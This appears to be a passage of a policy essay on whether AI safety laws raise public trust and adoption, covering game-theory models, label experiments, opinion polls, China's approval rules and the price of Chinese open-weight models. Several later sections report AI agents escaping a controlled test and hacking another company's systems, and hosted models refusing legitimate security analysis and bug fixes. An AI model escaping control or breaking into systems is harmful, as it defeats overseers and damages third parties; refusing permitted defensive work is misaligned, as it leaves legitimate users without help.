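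Illinois's audit rule only partly meets these conditions. It bans tying an auditor's fee to the result, which removes one reason to overlook faults but adds no reward for finding them. Customers would also need to know how often each auditor catches problems.

Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out companies that move to escape a rule, competition between countries' rules, and the race between developers. The model therefore helps explain when a rule could create trust, but not whether that trust would be worth the loss of competitiveness.

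### Trust and adoption as separate choices

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often, because a person can adopt AI and still check everything it produces. In the paper's main example, a user and a developer interact ten times. Each time, the user gains 4 if the AI is safe and loses 0.8 if it is unsafe. Wary users check every time and stop using the system after an unsafe result. Others check until they have seen three safe results in a row and then check a quarter of the time, which cuts the average from ten checks to fewer than five. Some users never check.

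Safety costs the developer 0.5 per round, and the fine for unsafe AI is only 0.1. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, while a safe one earns 3.5. If the user checks, the unsafe developer makes a single sale and averages only 0.39 per round. If everyone starts out willing to use AI, safety is more profitable when more than about 11 percent of users check.

Those users bear the cost of checking, but everyone benefits. Once all developers are safe, users who never check do best, so checking becomes rarer and unsafe AI becomes profitable again. When the cost is low, enough users keep checking that developers become fully safe. At a cost of 0.5 per check, safety rises and falls in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stop checking, developers take advantage of them, and adoption collapses.

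Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learn by trial and error instead of copying others. Some of these users kept experimenting with strategies, so checking continued at higher costs. With the most experimentation, 56 percent of developers were still safe when each check cost 2.

The model has three simple long-run outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that everyone uses, and safe AI that everyone uses. The last is stable when the fine exceeds the extra cost of safety. State laws may not meet this condition, because their highest fines are far below $50 million a year, a generous estimate of a large developer's compliance costs. However, a breach could also bring lawsuits and drive customers away.

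A law can make AI less safe if it reassures users so much that they stop checking products for safety, and its penalties are too weak to replace the pressure those checks put on developers. High adoption would then be poor evidence that the law had worked. Published test results help because they make checking easier, though hardly any user can check for a rare catastrophe.

### The same game played by language models

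In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had the language models GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the users, developers and regulators from the 2024 model. In single-round games, letting users base their trust on the regulator's reputation made the GPT-4o agents more trusting and more compliant. It had the opposite effect on the Mistral agents. The users mostly refused AI, and the developers and regulators neglected safety.

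The results changed again when the agents played ten rounds. Compliance among the GPT-4o agents started high and declined, while among the Mistral agents it dipped and then recovered. When the experimenters gave one agent a personality, such as that of a cautious user or a strict regulator, both models mostly ended up with no trust and no safety.

These agents are not substitutes for the public. Their choices may reflect the payoffs, attitudes in their training text, or the wording of the instructions, and the experiment cannot separate these influences. The two models also disagreed, which is a good reason not to use either to predict how people would respond to a safety law. The experiment does show how two older models behave in this game, which would matter if governments or companies let such systems help with regulation.

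### How much extra demand would repay a developer

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 100 users and earns a profit of 10 a year from each, or 1,000 in total. A safety rule costs it 1 per user, and 5 percent of its users leave for a less restricted rival, so its profit falls to 95 × 9 = 855. To get back to 1,000, it needs about 111 users (1,000 ÷ 9), which is 17 percent more than the 95 it has left and 11 percent more than it had before the rule.

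The required increase depends heavily on the cost of the rule. If the rule costs 0.05 per user and 1 percent of users leave, a rise of 1.5 percent would be enough. A cost of 0.05 may be more realistic for reporting and auditing duties at the largest developers, while a high spending floor could cost much more than 1 per user.

The number of new users who go to the rival also matters. In the table, the rival starts with 100 users and earns 10 from each, and in every row the regulated developer gains just enough users to restore its original profit.

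| Where the new users go | New users needed | Growth of the whole market | Change in rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the regulated developer | 16 | 8% | +5% |
| To both, in proportion to their present size | 34 | 17% | +23% |
| One third to the regulated developer | 48 | 24% | +37% |

In the second row, the rule has paid for itself, but the developer is less competitive than before because its rival now earns 23 percent more and can spend the difference on its next model. If both put all their profits into the contest described earlier, the regulated developer's chance of winning would fall from 50 to 45 percent with a power of 1, and to about 31 percent with a power of 4. Both claims would then be true, because the rule would have increased trust and sales while still handicapping the developer that paid for it.

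### Costs now and trust later

A developer starts paying to comply with a safety rule as soon as it takes effect, but trust may take years to grow. *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality Products?* (Panzar and Savage, 2011) describes a similar delay for firms that build a reputation without a law. These firms lose money until customers learn how good their products are, and then charge a premium that only just repays the loss.

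In the break-even example, the developer loses 145 a year until demand recovers. If demand rises by 17 percent after three years, the developer returns to its normal yearly profit but never recovers the 435 it has lost. A rise of 25 percent would raise yearly profit to 69 above normal. That would repay the loss a little over nine years after the rule began, or almost 16 years after if the developer values money 10 percent less for each year it has to wait.

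With the same discount, a permanent rise has to be about 23 percent for the rule to pay for itself if it begins after three years, and 27 percent if it begins after five. These calculations assume that the developer is still in the market when trust increases. A company with large reserves can wait, but a young one may run out of money first, and in a close race a few years of lower profits could make even a rich developer fall behind technically.

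A rule can also pay for itself by preventing a fall in demand, in which case no rise in trust would be visible. Suppose a serious accident would halve the developer's profit for three years, a loss of 1,500. Ignoring the discount, a rule that costs 145 a year would break even if it cut the yearly chance of such an accident by about 10 percentage points. The cheaper rule, which costs about 15 a year, would need a cut of only 1 point.

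## Experiments and surveys on whether safety rules raise trust and use

In the models of trust, a safety rule raises demand only if buyers notice it, believe it and act on it. Researchers have tested some of these steps by telling people that an AI product has passed an outside check, then asking how much they trust it. They usually use a certification label, which an independent body awards to products that meet its standard. A label is weaker than a law, but it similarly reassures buyers that someone other than the seller has examined the product.

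### Experiments with safety labels

The most encouraging figures come from *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski 2023), which surveyed 302 adults who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated both from 0 to 100. They then read about a label covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and rated the same AI again as if it had the label.

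| Average rating | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49 | 58 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 53 | 61 |
| Trust, low stakes | 67 | 73 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 72 | 76 |

The label made more difference for higher-stakes tasks, as expected if the trust claim is right. The effect might be large enough for a developer to recover its safety spending. Suppose people use an AI system whenever they rate their willingness above 50, and their ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread as in this survey. The share willing to use AI for a high-stakes task would then rise from about 54 to 64 percent. That is an increase of nearly a fifth, compared with the 17 percent more users that the developer in the earlier example needed to break even.

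The effect in this survey is probably close to the largest a label could have. Everyone saw the label, so there was no comparison group. Just before the second rating, participants answered a question about whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, which made it easy to guess what the researchers expected. Nobody used an AI system during the survey.

Experiments that show each person only one version of a product avoid much of this problem. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it an online bank's advisor should invest for them. One group had an AI advisor with no stated checks. A second had one certified by TÜV, a German inspection body best known for testing cars, and a third had one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly.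 The fourth group had a human advisor.

| Advisor | Trust (1 to 5) | Average amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no stated checks | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| AI, certified by TÜV | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 |

The differences among the three AI advisors were small enough to be due to chance. The published figures make it unlikely that the proof raised trust by more than a tenth of a point. Its effect on the sum invested is much less certain, because the amounts varied widely from person to person. A rough calculation puts that effect between a 6 percent fall and a 23 percent rise, so the experiment can't rule out a gain large enough to matter to a developer.

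The wording may also have weakened the treatment, because participants who got the certified advisor read that certification did not ensure the advisor worked correctly. The caveat seems fair, though, since an honest regulator would have to admit the same about a safety law.

Results affected trust much more than certificates did. At the end, half of the participants learned that their advisor had gained 10 percent a year for five years, and the other half learned that it had lost 3 percent a year. The two groups then gave substantially different ratings of trust and dependability. Participants who trusted the advisor more also invested more, and trust accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the amounts. So trust did seem to matter to how people would invest their (imaginary) money, even though the certificate had not created that trust.

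People may overestimate how much a certificate would sway them. Tausch and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which about 71 percent of investors who had used automated advisors called certification very important. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found a similar mismatch. Seals generally made no difference to participants' trust in an AI system, yet participants most wanted mathematical verification, the type of seal they understood least. Seals did increase trust in the AI among people who trusted the institution that issued them.

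These results may be mixed because labels help moderately trustworthy products most and do little for products that people already trust or thoroughly distrust, an explanation that *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes. If so, a safety law would help a little-known developer more than a famous one. But the researchers who applied this theory to AI labels used it to explain why their own experiment had found no effect, which is weaker support than a successful prediction.

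The newest experiments are more favourable. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which a label raised trust in AI and the intention to use it, whether the stakes were high or low. Labels that listed the principles behind them worked better than a mark alone. The first study compared people who saw a label with people who did not. Its 128 participants were recruited through social media and direct messages and had an average age of 28, so their responses are a poor guide to how a hospital or a bank chooses software.

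De Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a labelled AI system trusted an unlabelled one less. A regulated developer needs this difference in trust to gain on its rivals, and customers must be able to see which products the law covers for it to arise. A published safety framework doesn't show them this very well, since few people choosing a chatbot will look one up.

These studies all measured ratings, intentions or imaginary investments rather than purchases or real use, and they tested labels and seals, not laws. A law would normally cover every product sold in a place, so customers there would see no contrast between safe and unsafe brands. Most of them would also hear about the law from the news instead of seeing a mark on the product when choosing.

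Some safety duties could lower trust at first. Incident reporting and published test results would draw attention to faults that people had not thought about, even if these duties made the products safer. In an experiment that did not vary regulation, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed people in the United Kingdom descriptions of AI used for taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Descriptions of efficiency gains raised trust in government but reduced people's sense of control. When the descriptions stressed that the AI's decisions were hard to understand, reverse or challenge, both fell sharply.

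### Support for rules

Showing that people want safety rules is much easier than showing that the rules would change what people do. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between imaginary packages whose features varied at random, so the researchers could work out how much each feature mattered.

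People in this study chose between proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This gap was about four times as large as the gap for either of the other two features. People favored safety-first proposals in all seven countries, although the gap in China was small enough to be due to chance.

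The experiment shows what kind of rule people prefer. Participants did not have to say whether they would use AI more under that rule, and the safer option did not come with a higher price or a worse chatbot.

American polls have the same limitation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) reported that 86 percent of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9 percent opposed it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that month, 73 percent said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23 percent said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of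 innovation* (2026) reports that 80 percent of 1,002 voters polled in May put protecting the public before promoting innovation.

Those are large majorities, and the Quinnipiac question at least included a downside. But people easily accept a slowdown in the abstract. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults in September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also thought the country had to develop AI faster than China. A policy that satisfied both preferences would have to slow Chinese developers too.

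Support for rules is common even among people who already use AI frequently. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October survey in which 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation and 12 percent wanted less. Among frequent users, 62 percent wanted more, as did 57 percent of those who said they loved the technology. The lack of regulation had evidently not stopped these people from using AI, though some might use it for more things under stricter rules.

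### More use without more trust

Use of AI has grown quickly while trust has stayed low, which is the main difficulty for the trust claim. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier poll published in March under the same title, asked 1,397 adults which tasks on a list they had used AI for and how much of the time they thought they could trust AI-generated information. The table compares their answers with those that Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) collected eleven months earlier.

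| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Used it to analyse data | 17% | 27% |
| Used it for school or work projects | 24% | 27% |
| Used it to create images | 16% | 24% |
| Never used AI | 33% | 27% |
| Trust its information most or almost all of the time | 22% | 21% |

Whether 21 percent is low depends on the question. Another 49 percent said they could trust AI "only some of the time", which is a sensible view of a tool that makes mistakes. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) surveyed 1,090 adults in November 2025, and half had some or a lot of trust in the information AI provided. Neither question measures whether people believe AI developers take enough care, which is closer to what a safety law would address.

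Trust stayed flat while use rose, which suggests that people didn't need to trust AI more before they started using it.

In NORC's survey, people who used AI more in their personal lives also trusted it more. Only 20 percent of those who had never used it reported some or a lot of trust. The share was 56 percent among people who used it occasionally, 73 percent among those who used it every week and 80 percent among those who used it every day. These figures seem to support the trust claim, but NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other.

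That idea can be checked roughly. Between April and November 2025, the share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51 to 38 percent. If new users had become as trusting as existing users with the same habits, this shift would have raised the share of all Americans with at least some trust from about 43 to 51 percent. NORC asked about trust only in November, so its data can't be used to tell whether that happened. But Quinnipiac asked about trust before and after a similar rise in use and found no increase in trust. The more trusting people probably took up AI first, and later users remained doubtful after they started. Alternatively, experience may have built trust while bad news reduced it by about as much.

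People can also use a product they consider bad for society. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 ABC News and Washington Post poll in which 57 percent of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50 percent called it good for them personally. Someone who holds both views has little reason to give up AI. In the same poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and refusing to use a chatbot doesn't protect anyone from that.

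The frontier laws deal mostly with catastrophes, which can harm people whether or not they use AI. This is a serious problem for the claim that safety rules raise use by raising trust, because a law could make people much less worried about catastrophes without giving them a new reason to use AI. Rules against everyday failures, such as wrong medical advice or leaked personal data, should affect use more, because customers can avoid those risks by not using AI.

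### Whether distrust limits high-stakes uses

Supporters of the trust claim can reply that distrust limits the uses where a mistake would do real harm. Some poll results on specific tasks fit this. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 51 percent of adults had used AI for research, but only 20 percent for medical advice and 15 percent for personal advice. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults taken before the November midterm elections. In that poll, 21 percent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10 percent to decide whom to vote for.

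These gaps may have little to do with trust, however, because many people had no medical question that year and some never look up candidates. A better test would compare how many people who needed medical advice turned to AI under different rules. Without such a test, the fact that a fifth of all adults have already asked AI for medical advice is at least as striking as the gap.

Quinnipiac came closer to measuring trust when it asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81 percent wanted both the AI and a human to read them, 14 percent wanted only a human, and 3 percent wanted only the AI.

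So 84 percent would accept AI as part of the process, but their caution would still cost the industry money, because a hospital that must pay a radiologist for every scan saves less and will pay less for the software. A safety law might not change this much, since most people wanted a human even when asked to assume the AI had been proven accurate. They may have wanted someone to explain the result or to hold responsible.

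According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 32 percent of employed people in the March Quinnipiac poll used AI on the job. The share was 49 percent among white-collar workers and 18 percent among blue-collar workers. The kind of work probably explains most of that difference, so these data don't suggest that trust is the main limit on AI use at work either.

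In November 2025, NORC found that 55 percent of people aged 18 to 29 had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 42 percent of those aged 30 to 44. Yet 58 percent of each group used AI at work. Employers often choose the tools, so employees' own trust may matter little. Across all ages, the share who never used AI at work fell from 58 to 45 percent in seven months.

These polls surveyed employees, whose answers do not show which tasks their employers have kept away from AI. A bank that uses AI to draft emails but bars it from approving loans would count as an adopter. It therefore remains plausible that distrust holds back the most valuable business uses, but the polls contain little evidence for it.

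Public hostility can also hurt developers even if they lose no customers. In March, 65 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, and a developer that cannot build data centres will run short of compute. Safety spending would do little to reduce this opposition, since 72 percent of those opposed cited electricity costs and 64 percent cited water use.

### The incidents of summer 2026

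During the summer, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Opinion polls changed less than one might expect. If fear of accidents keeps people from using AI, the incident should have reduced both trust and use.

| Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% in March | 53% in September |
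| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos, from The Straits Times) | 36% in August | 39% in September |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60% in December 2025 | 66% in October |
| AI is a top-five priority for the president and Congress (Navigator Research) | 11% in August | 21% in October |

The 3-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll could be due to chance with samples of this size, although the August figure may already include some reaction to the news. Quinnipiac's measure did not rise between March and September. It had risen 11 points in the eleven months before March, well before the incident, so that larger change in opinion must have had other causes.

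People did come to see the issue as more urgent. The share who wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority nearly doubled between August and October. But in September, several AI executives also called for a slower pace, and an Anthropic researcher who feared that AI could wipe out humanity publicly resigned. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. Nobody can say how much of the new urgency was due to the hacking, the warnings, or an election campaign in which politicians were talking about both.

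The available evidence on use comes mostly from the companies. OpenAI counted more than a billion regular users in September, and Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast in the third quarter. A customer frightened by one developer may move to another, and revenue can grow because existing customers use AI more heavily. Even so, either fact would be hard to explain if people were abandoning AI in general.

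A worse accident might still do harm. The summer's incident injured no one as far as the public knows, and most people had no connection to the company whose systems OpenAI's agents entered, so it is of little use in predicting how customers would react if an AI system caused deaths in a hospital or emptied people's bank accounts.

### Whether people trust the enforcers

Relying on a safety law means relying on whoever enforces it, and many Americans are unwilling to do that. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two thirds of 2,064 adults surveyed in May thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that AI was used appropriately. In September, the AP-NORC poll that Labow reports found that 39 percent trusted neither the Democrats nor the Republicans to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either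 party.

Americans' doubts about government policy on AI may matter a great deal, because Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals worked only for people who trusted the issuer. If a government safety mark raised trust by 9 points, as the Swiss label did in high-stakes cases, but only among the third of Americans who do not doubt that policy, the average rise would be 3 points.

Developers are no better placed to reassure the public themselves. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In June, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that only 9 percent of 1,690 adults thought regulations proposed by the industry were mainly meant to protect the public. This distrust probably makes it harder for the companies' own standards under the White House accord to reassure people, and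 for developers to win customers by lobbying for a law.

When Navigator Research asked people to choose up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 percent chose experts outside both government and the industry. A new federal agency came second with 33 percent, and AI companies got 21 percent. However, the form of the question affects such rankings. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 1,001 voters split almost evenly over who should oversee AI, with 28 percent choosing the technology industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. The answers Fox News reported did not include independent experts.

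Outside audits fit the public's preference best, if people believe the auditors are independent. Scharowski also interviewed 12 people about AI labels, and they stressed that auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they check. Illinois's law will not fully meet that standard, because the developer still pays its auditor.

Confidence in regulators varies a lot between countries, so the same law could affect trust differently in each. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a KPMG study from early that year in which 86 percent of people in China, 70 percent in India, 49 percent in the United States and 45 percent in the United Kingdom were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI. These answers are old, and people in China may be reluctant to criticize their government in a survey. But if the differences are real, a safety rule would raise trust more in China than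 in the United States, where the debate about its cost to developers is loudest.

People can also want regulation without trusting the regulator. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found in American survey data from 2023 that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing or banning AI development. Lundgren and Tallberg found no such link in the seven countries they surveyed when they asked whether AI needed regulation at all. The two surveys differ in time and place, and supporting a ban takes more confidence in government than wanting rules in general. Many people apparently want the government to regulate AI but doubt that it will do so well. They would need to see a new law work before it gave them any reason to change how they use AI.

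## How AI developers under stricter and looser rules have fared

Since 2023, Chinese developers have needed official approval to launch a chatbot for the public, while Western developers could launch without it. Chinese developers have still narrowed the gap with American models. Opponents of American safety rules usually mean China when they name a less restricted rival. China's record is the closest thing to a real test of the claim that such rules make developers less competitive, although Chinese officials were testing mainly for forbidden political content.

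### China's rules and Baidu's wait

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, its rules on synthetic voices and faces in early 2023, and its rules on generative AI in August 2023, according to Mint. The generative AI rules created an approval process. Sheehan (2026) explains in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that a developer must register its model with the government and test it before release. The developer asks the model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from subversion of the state to age discrimination, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be "correct". The developer must also screen its training data.

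Baidu, the Chinese search company, unveiled its chatbot ERNIE Bot in March 2023. In late August its chief executive, Robin Li, was still waiting for permission to put it into consumer apps (South China Morning Post, *Baidu sees China’s ‘pro-innovation” AI regulations auguring well for Ernie Bot*). The bot opened to everyone on 31 August (TRT World, *China's Baidu rolls out its ChatGPT rival ERNIE Bot to public*), about five and a half months after it was unveiled.

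The rules had taken effect only 16 days earlier, so for most of the delay Baidu was waiting for officials to finish writing them. If the test had already been settled, the delay might have been much shorter. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, Chinese companies across the industry put off chatbot launches for months while the regulator finalised the rules, then released several major products once they were in force.

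Baidu lost months of sales, but it faced little competition at home from less restricted rivals, because neither ChatGPT nor Google's Bard was available in China. Sheehan reports that some other companies looked at the requirements and dropped generative AI for industrial uses, so any count of today's successful Chinese models leaves them out.

China has since added duties closer to the ones American lawmakers are debating. A May 2026 policy requires developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, The Standard reports, and officials have begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. These duties are too new to have had much effect on how developers there have fared.

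### How far behind Chinese models are

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, while the leading American ones are closed. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who works on language models, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Raschka looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's benchmark score.

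By this method, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind when it came out, according to HeadTopics' Japanese summary, *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at release.

Other estimates are mostly larger. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated it at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that the lag depended heavily on whether the test questions were public. Tom's Hardware's later article *Beijing's AI ambitions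 are under threat* cites an Epoch AI comparison of two models.

| What was compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December (Raschka) | 3 months |
| Average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

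The private benchmarks deserve extra weight because a developer can't tune its model to questions it has never seen. Mint quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describing the performance gap as "effectively closed", which is hard to reconcile with most of the results in this table.

All these figures also compare only publicly available models. If American developers hold back their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the measured gap shrinks even if Chinese developers make no progress.

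Chinese developers are less than a year behind, even by the least favorable figure. Sheehan says that in mid-2023, when the approval rules began, the best Chinese models were far behind and the gap looked likely to widen.

### What the Chinese record can show

Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, concludes that a country can regulate AI and still compete. He argues that China largely caught up with the United States during four years in which it had the most burdensome AI rules in the world. He thinks capital, researchers and computing power matter far more than regulation, and he does not claim that the rules caused China's progress. The same three factors, he says, have also helped American companies regain some of their lead over the past year.

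He does credit China's approach to regulation. Officials issued narrow rules quickly, left the details to technical standards that companies helped write, and learned from years of meetings with developers, which made enforcement faster and more reasonable. He adds that the American proposals under serious consideration in June would have demanded much less than China's rules do.

Other factors make it hard to isolate the effect of the rules. Sheehan himself says that China produces more top AI researchers than any other country. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups, subsidised computing and state-backed laboratories, though it credits private companies with most of the growth and calls some of the support wasteful. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites federal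 findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities.

Chip controls had the opposite effect. The US government has cut off China's access to the most advanced AI chips, and ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is a fifth of the threshold at which the American state laws apply.

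With so many factors involved, the rules could have had almost any effect. Suppose they set Chinese developers back six months while talent, subsidies and copying moved them ahead two years. The record would still match Sheehan's description, even though the rules had slowed developers considerably.

A Chinese developer can train its model first and teach it to pass a political test afterwards, which probably takes little compute away from capability research. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. China's success is therefore weak evidence about how a 25 percent spending floor would affect competitiveness. It does count against the bleaker predictions about safety duties, because Chinese developers got within months of the frontier despite having to test and register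 their models and wait for approval.

### Why American companies use Chinese models

Some American companies have already switched part of their work to Chinese models, and their reasons show what a less restricted rival can offer. House committees looked into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees found that businesses adopt these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough to compete with American ones, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The committees' Republican chairmen consider the trend a danger to national security, so they have no obvious motive to praise the models.

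Chinese models cost far less than Anthropic's Fable. A million tokens of output, or about 750,000 words, cost $50 from Fable, $4.40 from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to Fortune (2026). Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, halved its AI spending by pushing employees towards Chinese models.

Safety rules can explain very little of the price gap between Fable and GLM-5.2. Even if they accounted for a quarter of Fable's price, far more than any estimate of present costs supports, abolishing them would lower it from $50 to $37.50, still more than eight times the price of GLM-5.2. Some of the gap exists because Chinese developers sell at a loss. The House Homeland Security Committee says they sustain those losses with state investment and subsidised compute.

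PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* reports that Amazon's Ergo launched at a tenth of the price of closed models that outperform it. So a company based in the United States can undercut Anthropic by that much, at least if its customers will accept a model only as capable as older ones.

Many companies will use Chinese models for part of their work. According to OrissaPOST's *Congressional committees probe DoorDash's use of Chinese AI model*, DoorDash sends difficult code reviews to an American frontier model and simpler ones to Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, and said the combination performed better and cost less than its previous setup.

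Open models also appeal to businesses because a company that runs a model on its own machines keeps its data to itself, and nobody else can switch the model off. On 12 June 2026 a US export order required Anthropic to stop serving Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so every customer lost access, including Americans, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), an account of Mozilla's report. The order gave businesses a good reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve, though it had nothing to do with safety spending. Most of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese.

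How much business American developers have lost depends on the measure. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to many models. In the week to 3 December, Chinese laboratories produced 73 percent of its tokens and American ones 19 percent, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. But the same article reports that American models had 81 percent of the app-download market in the third quarter. Closed providers also took 96 percent of the revenue that models earned on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation figure that Tom's Hardware cites. That figure is old for this market, but it shows how a developer can keep most of the revenue even after losing most of the volume.

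Closed models also do better in large companies. Among teams there adding AI to their software, 73 percent of those using closed models had put them into service, compared with 57 percent of those using open ones. Developers who had abandoned open models complained more about weak performance, difficult integration and upkeep than those who stayed. A safety law for American developers would not fix these ordinary commercial weaknesses.

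### When safeguards turn customers away

In one well-documented case, an American company turned to a Chinese model because guardrails on American ones blocked its requests. Hugging Face was investigating the July intrusion by OpenAI's escaped agents and needed a model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Its staff first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but the requests were blocked because they contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

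David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also cited a software developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on.

Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Running GLM-5.2 in-house also kept stolen credentials off other companies' servers, so it might have been the better choice even without the refusals.

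The case still shows that a developer loses customers when its guardrails block defenders along with attackers, though the loss may never appear in its accounts. But the developers had chosen these guardrails themselves. A law that punished every harmful answer could make the problem worse by encouraging more refusals. A law could also reduce the problem by letting developers relax the limits for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked.

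Security work is also more likely than most work to run into guardrails. Few of DoorDash's code reviews or Airbnb's customer-service chats would run into one, which suggests that lighter safeguards explain a small part of the switch to Chinese models. Price explains the most, followed by openness, though nobody has published a survey asking companies to rank these three reasons.

### The European Union

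European customers have had to wait for some AI products. Google kept its Bard chatbot out of the EU for about two months in 2023 after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions. Apple announced its AI features in June 2024 but withheld them from European iPhones until the following spring, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The AI Act caused neither delay, since its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025.

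Investment figures are just as hard to interpret, because a few very large deals can make a continent look as if it is booming or failing. In *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), IT infrastructure appears to take 65 percent of European AI venture capital in 2025, but most of that comes from a single entry in the data. For EU members alone, the share is 28 percent, with no recovery above the 2021 level.

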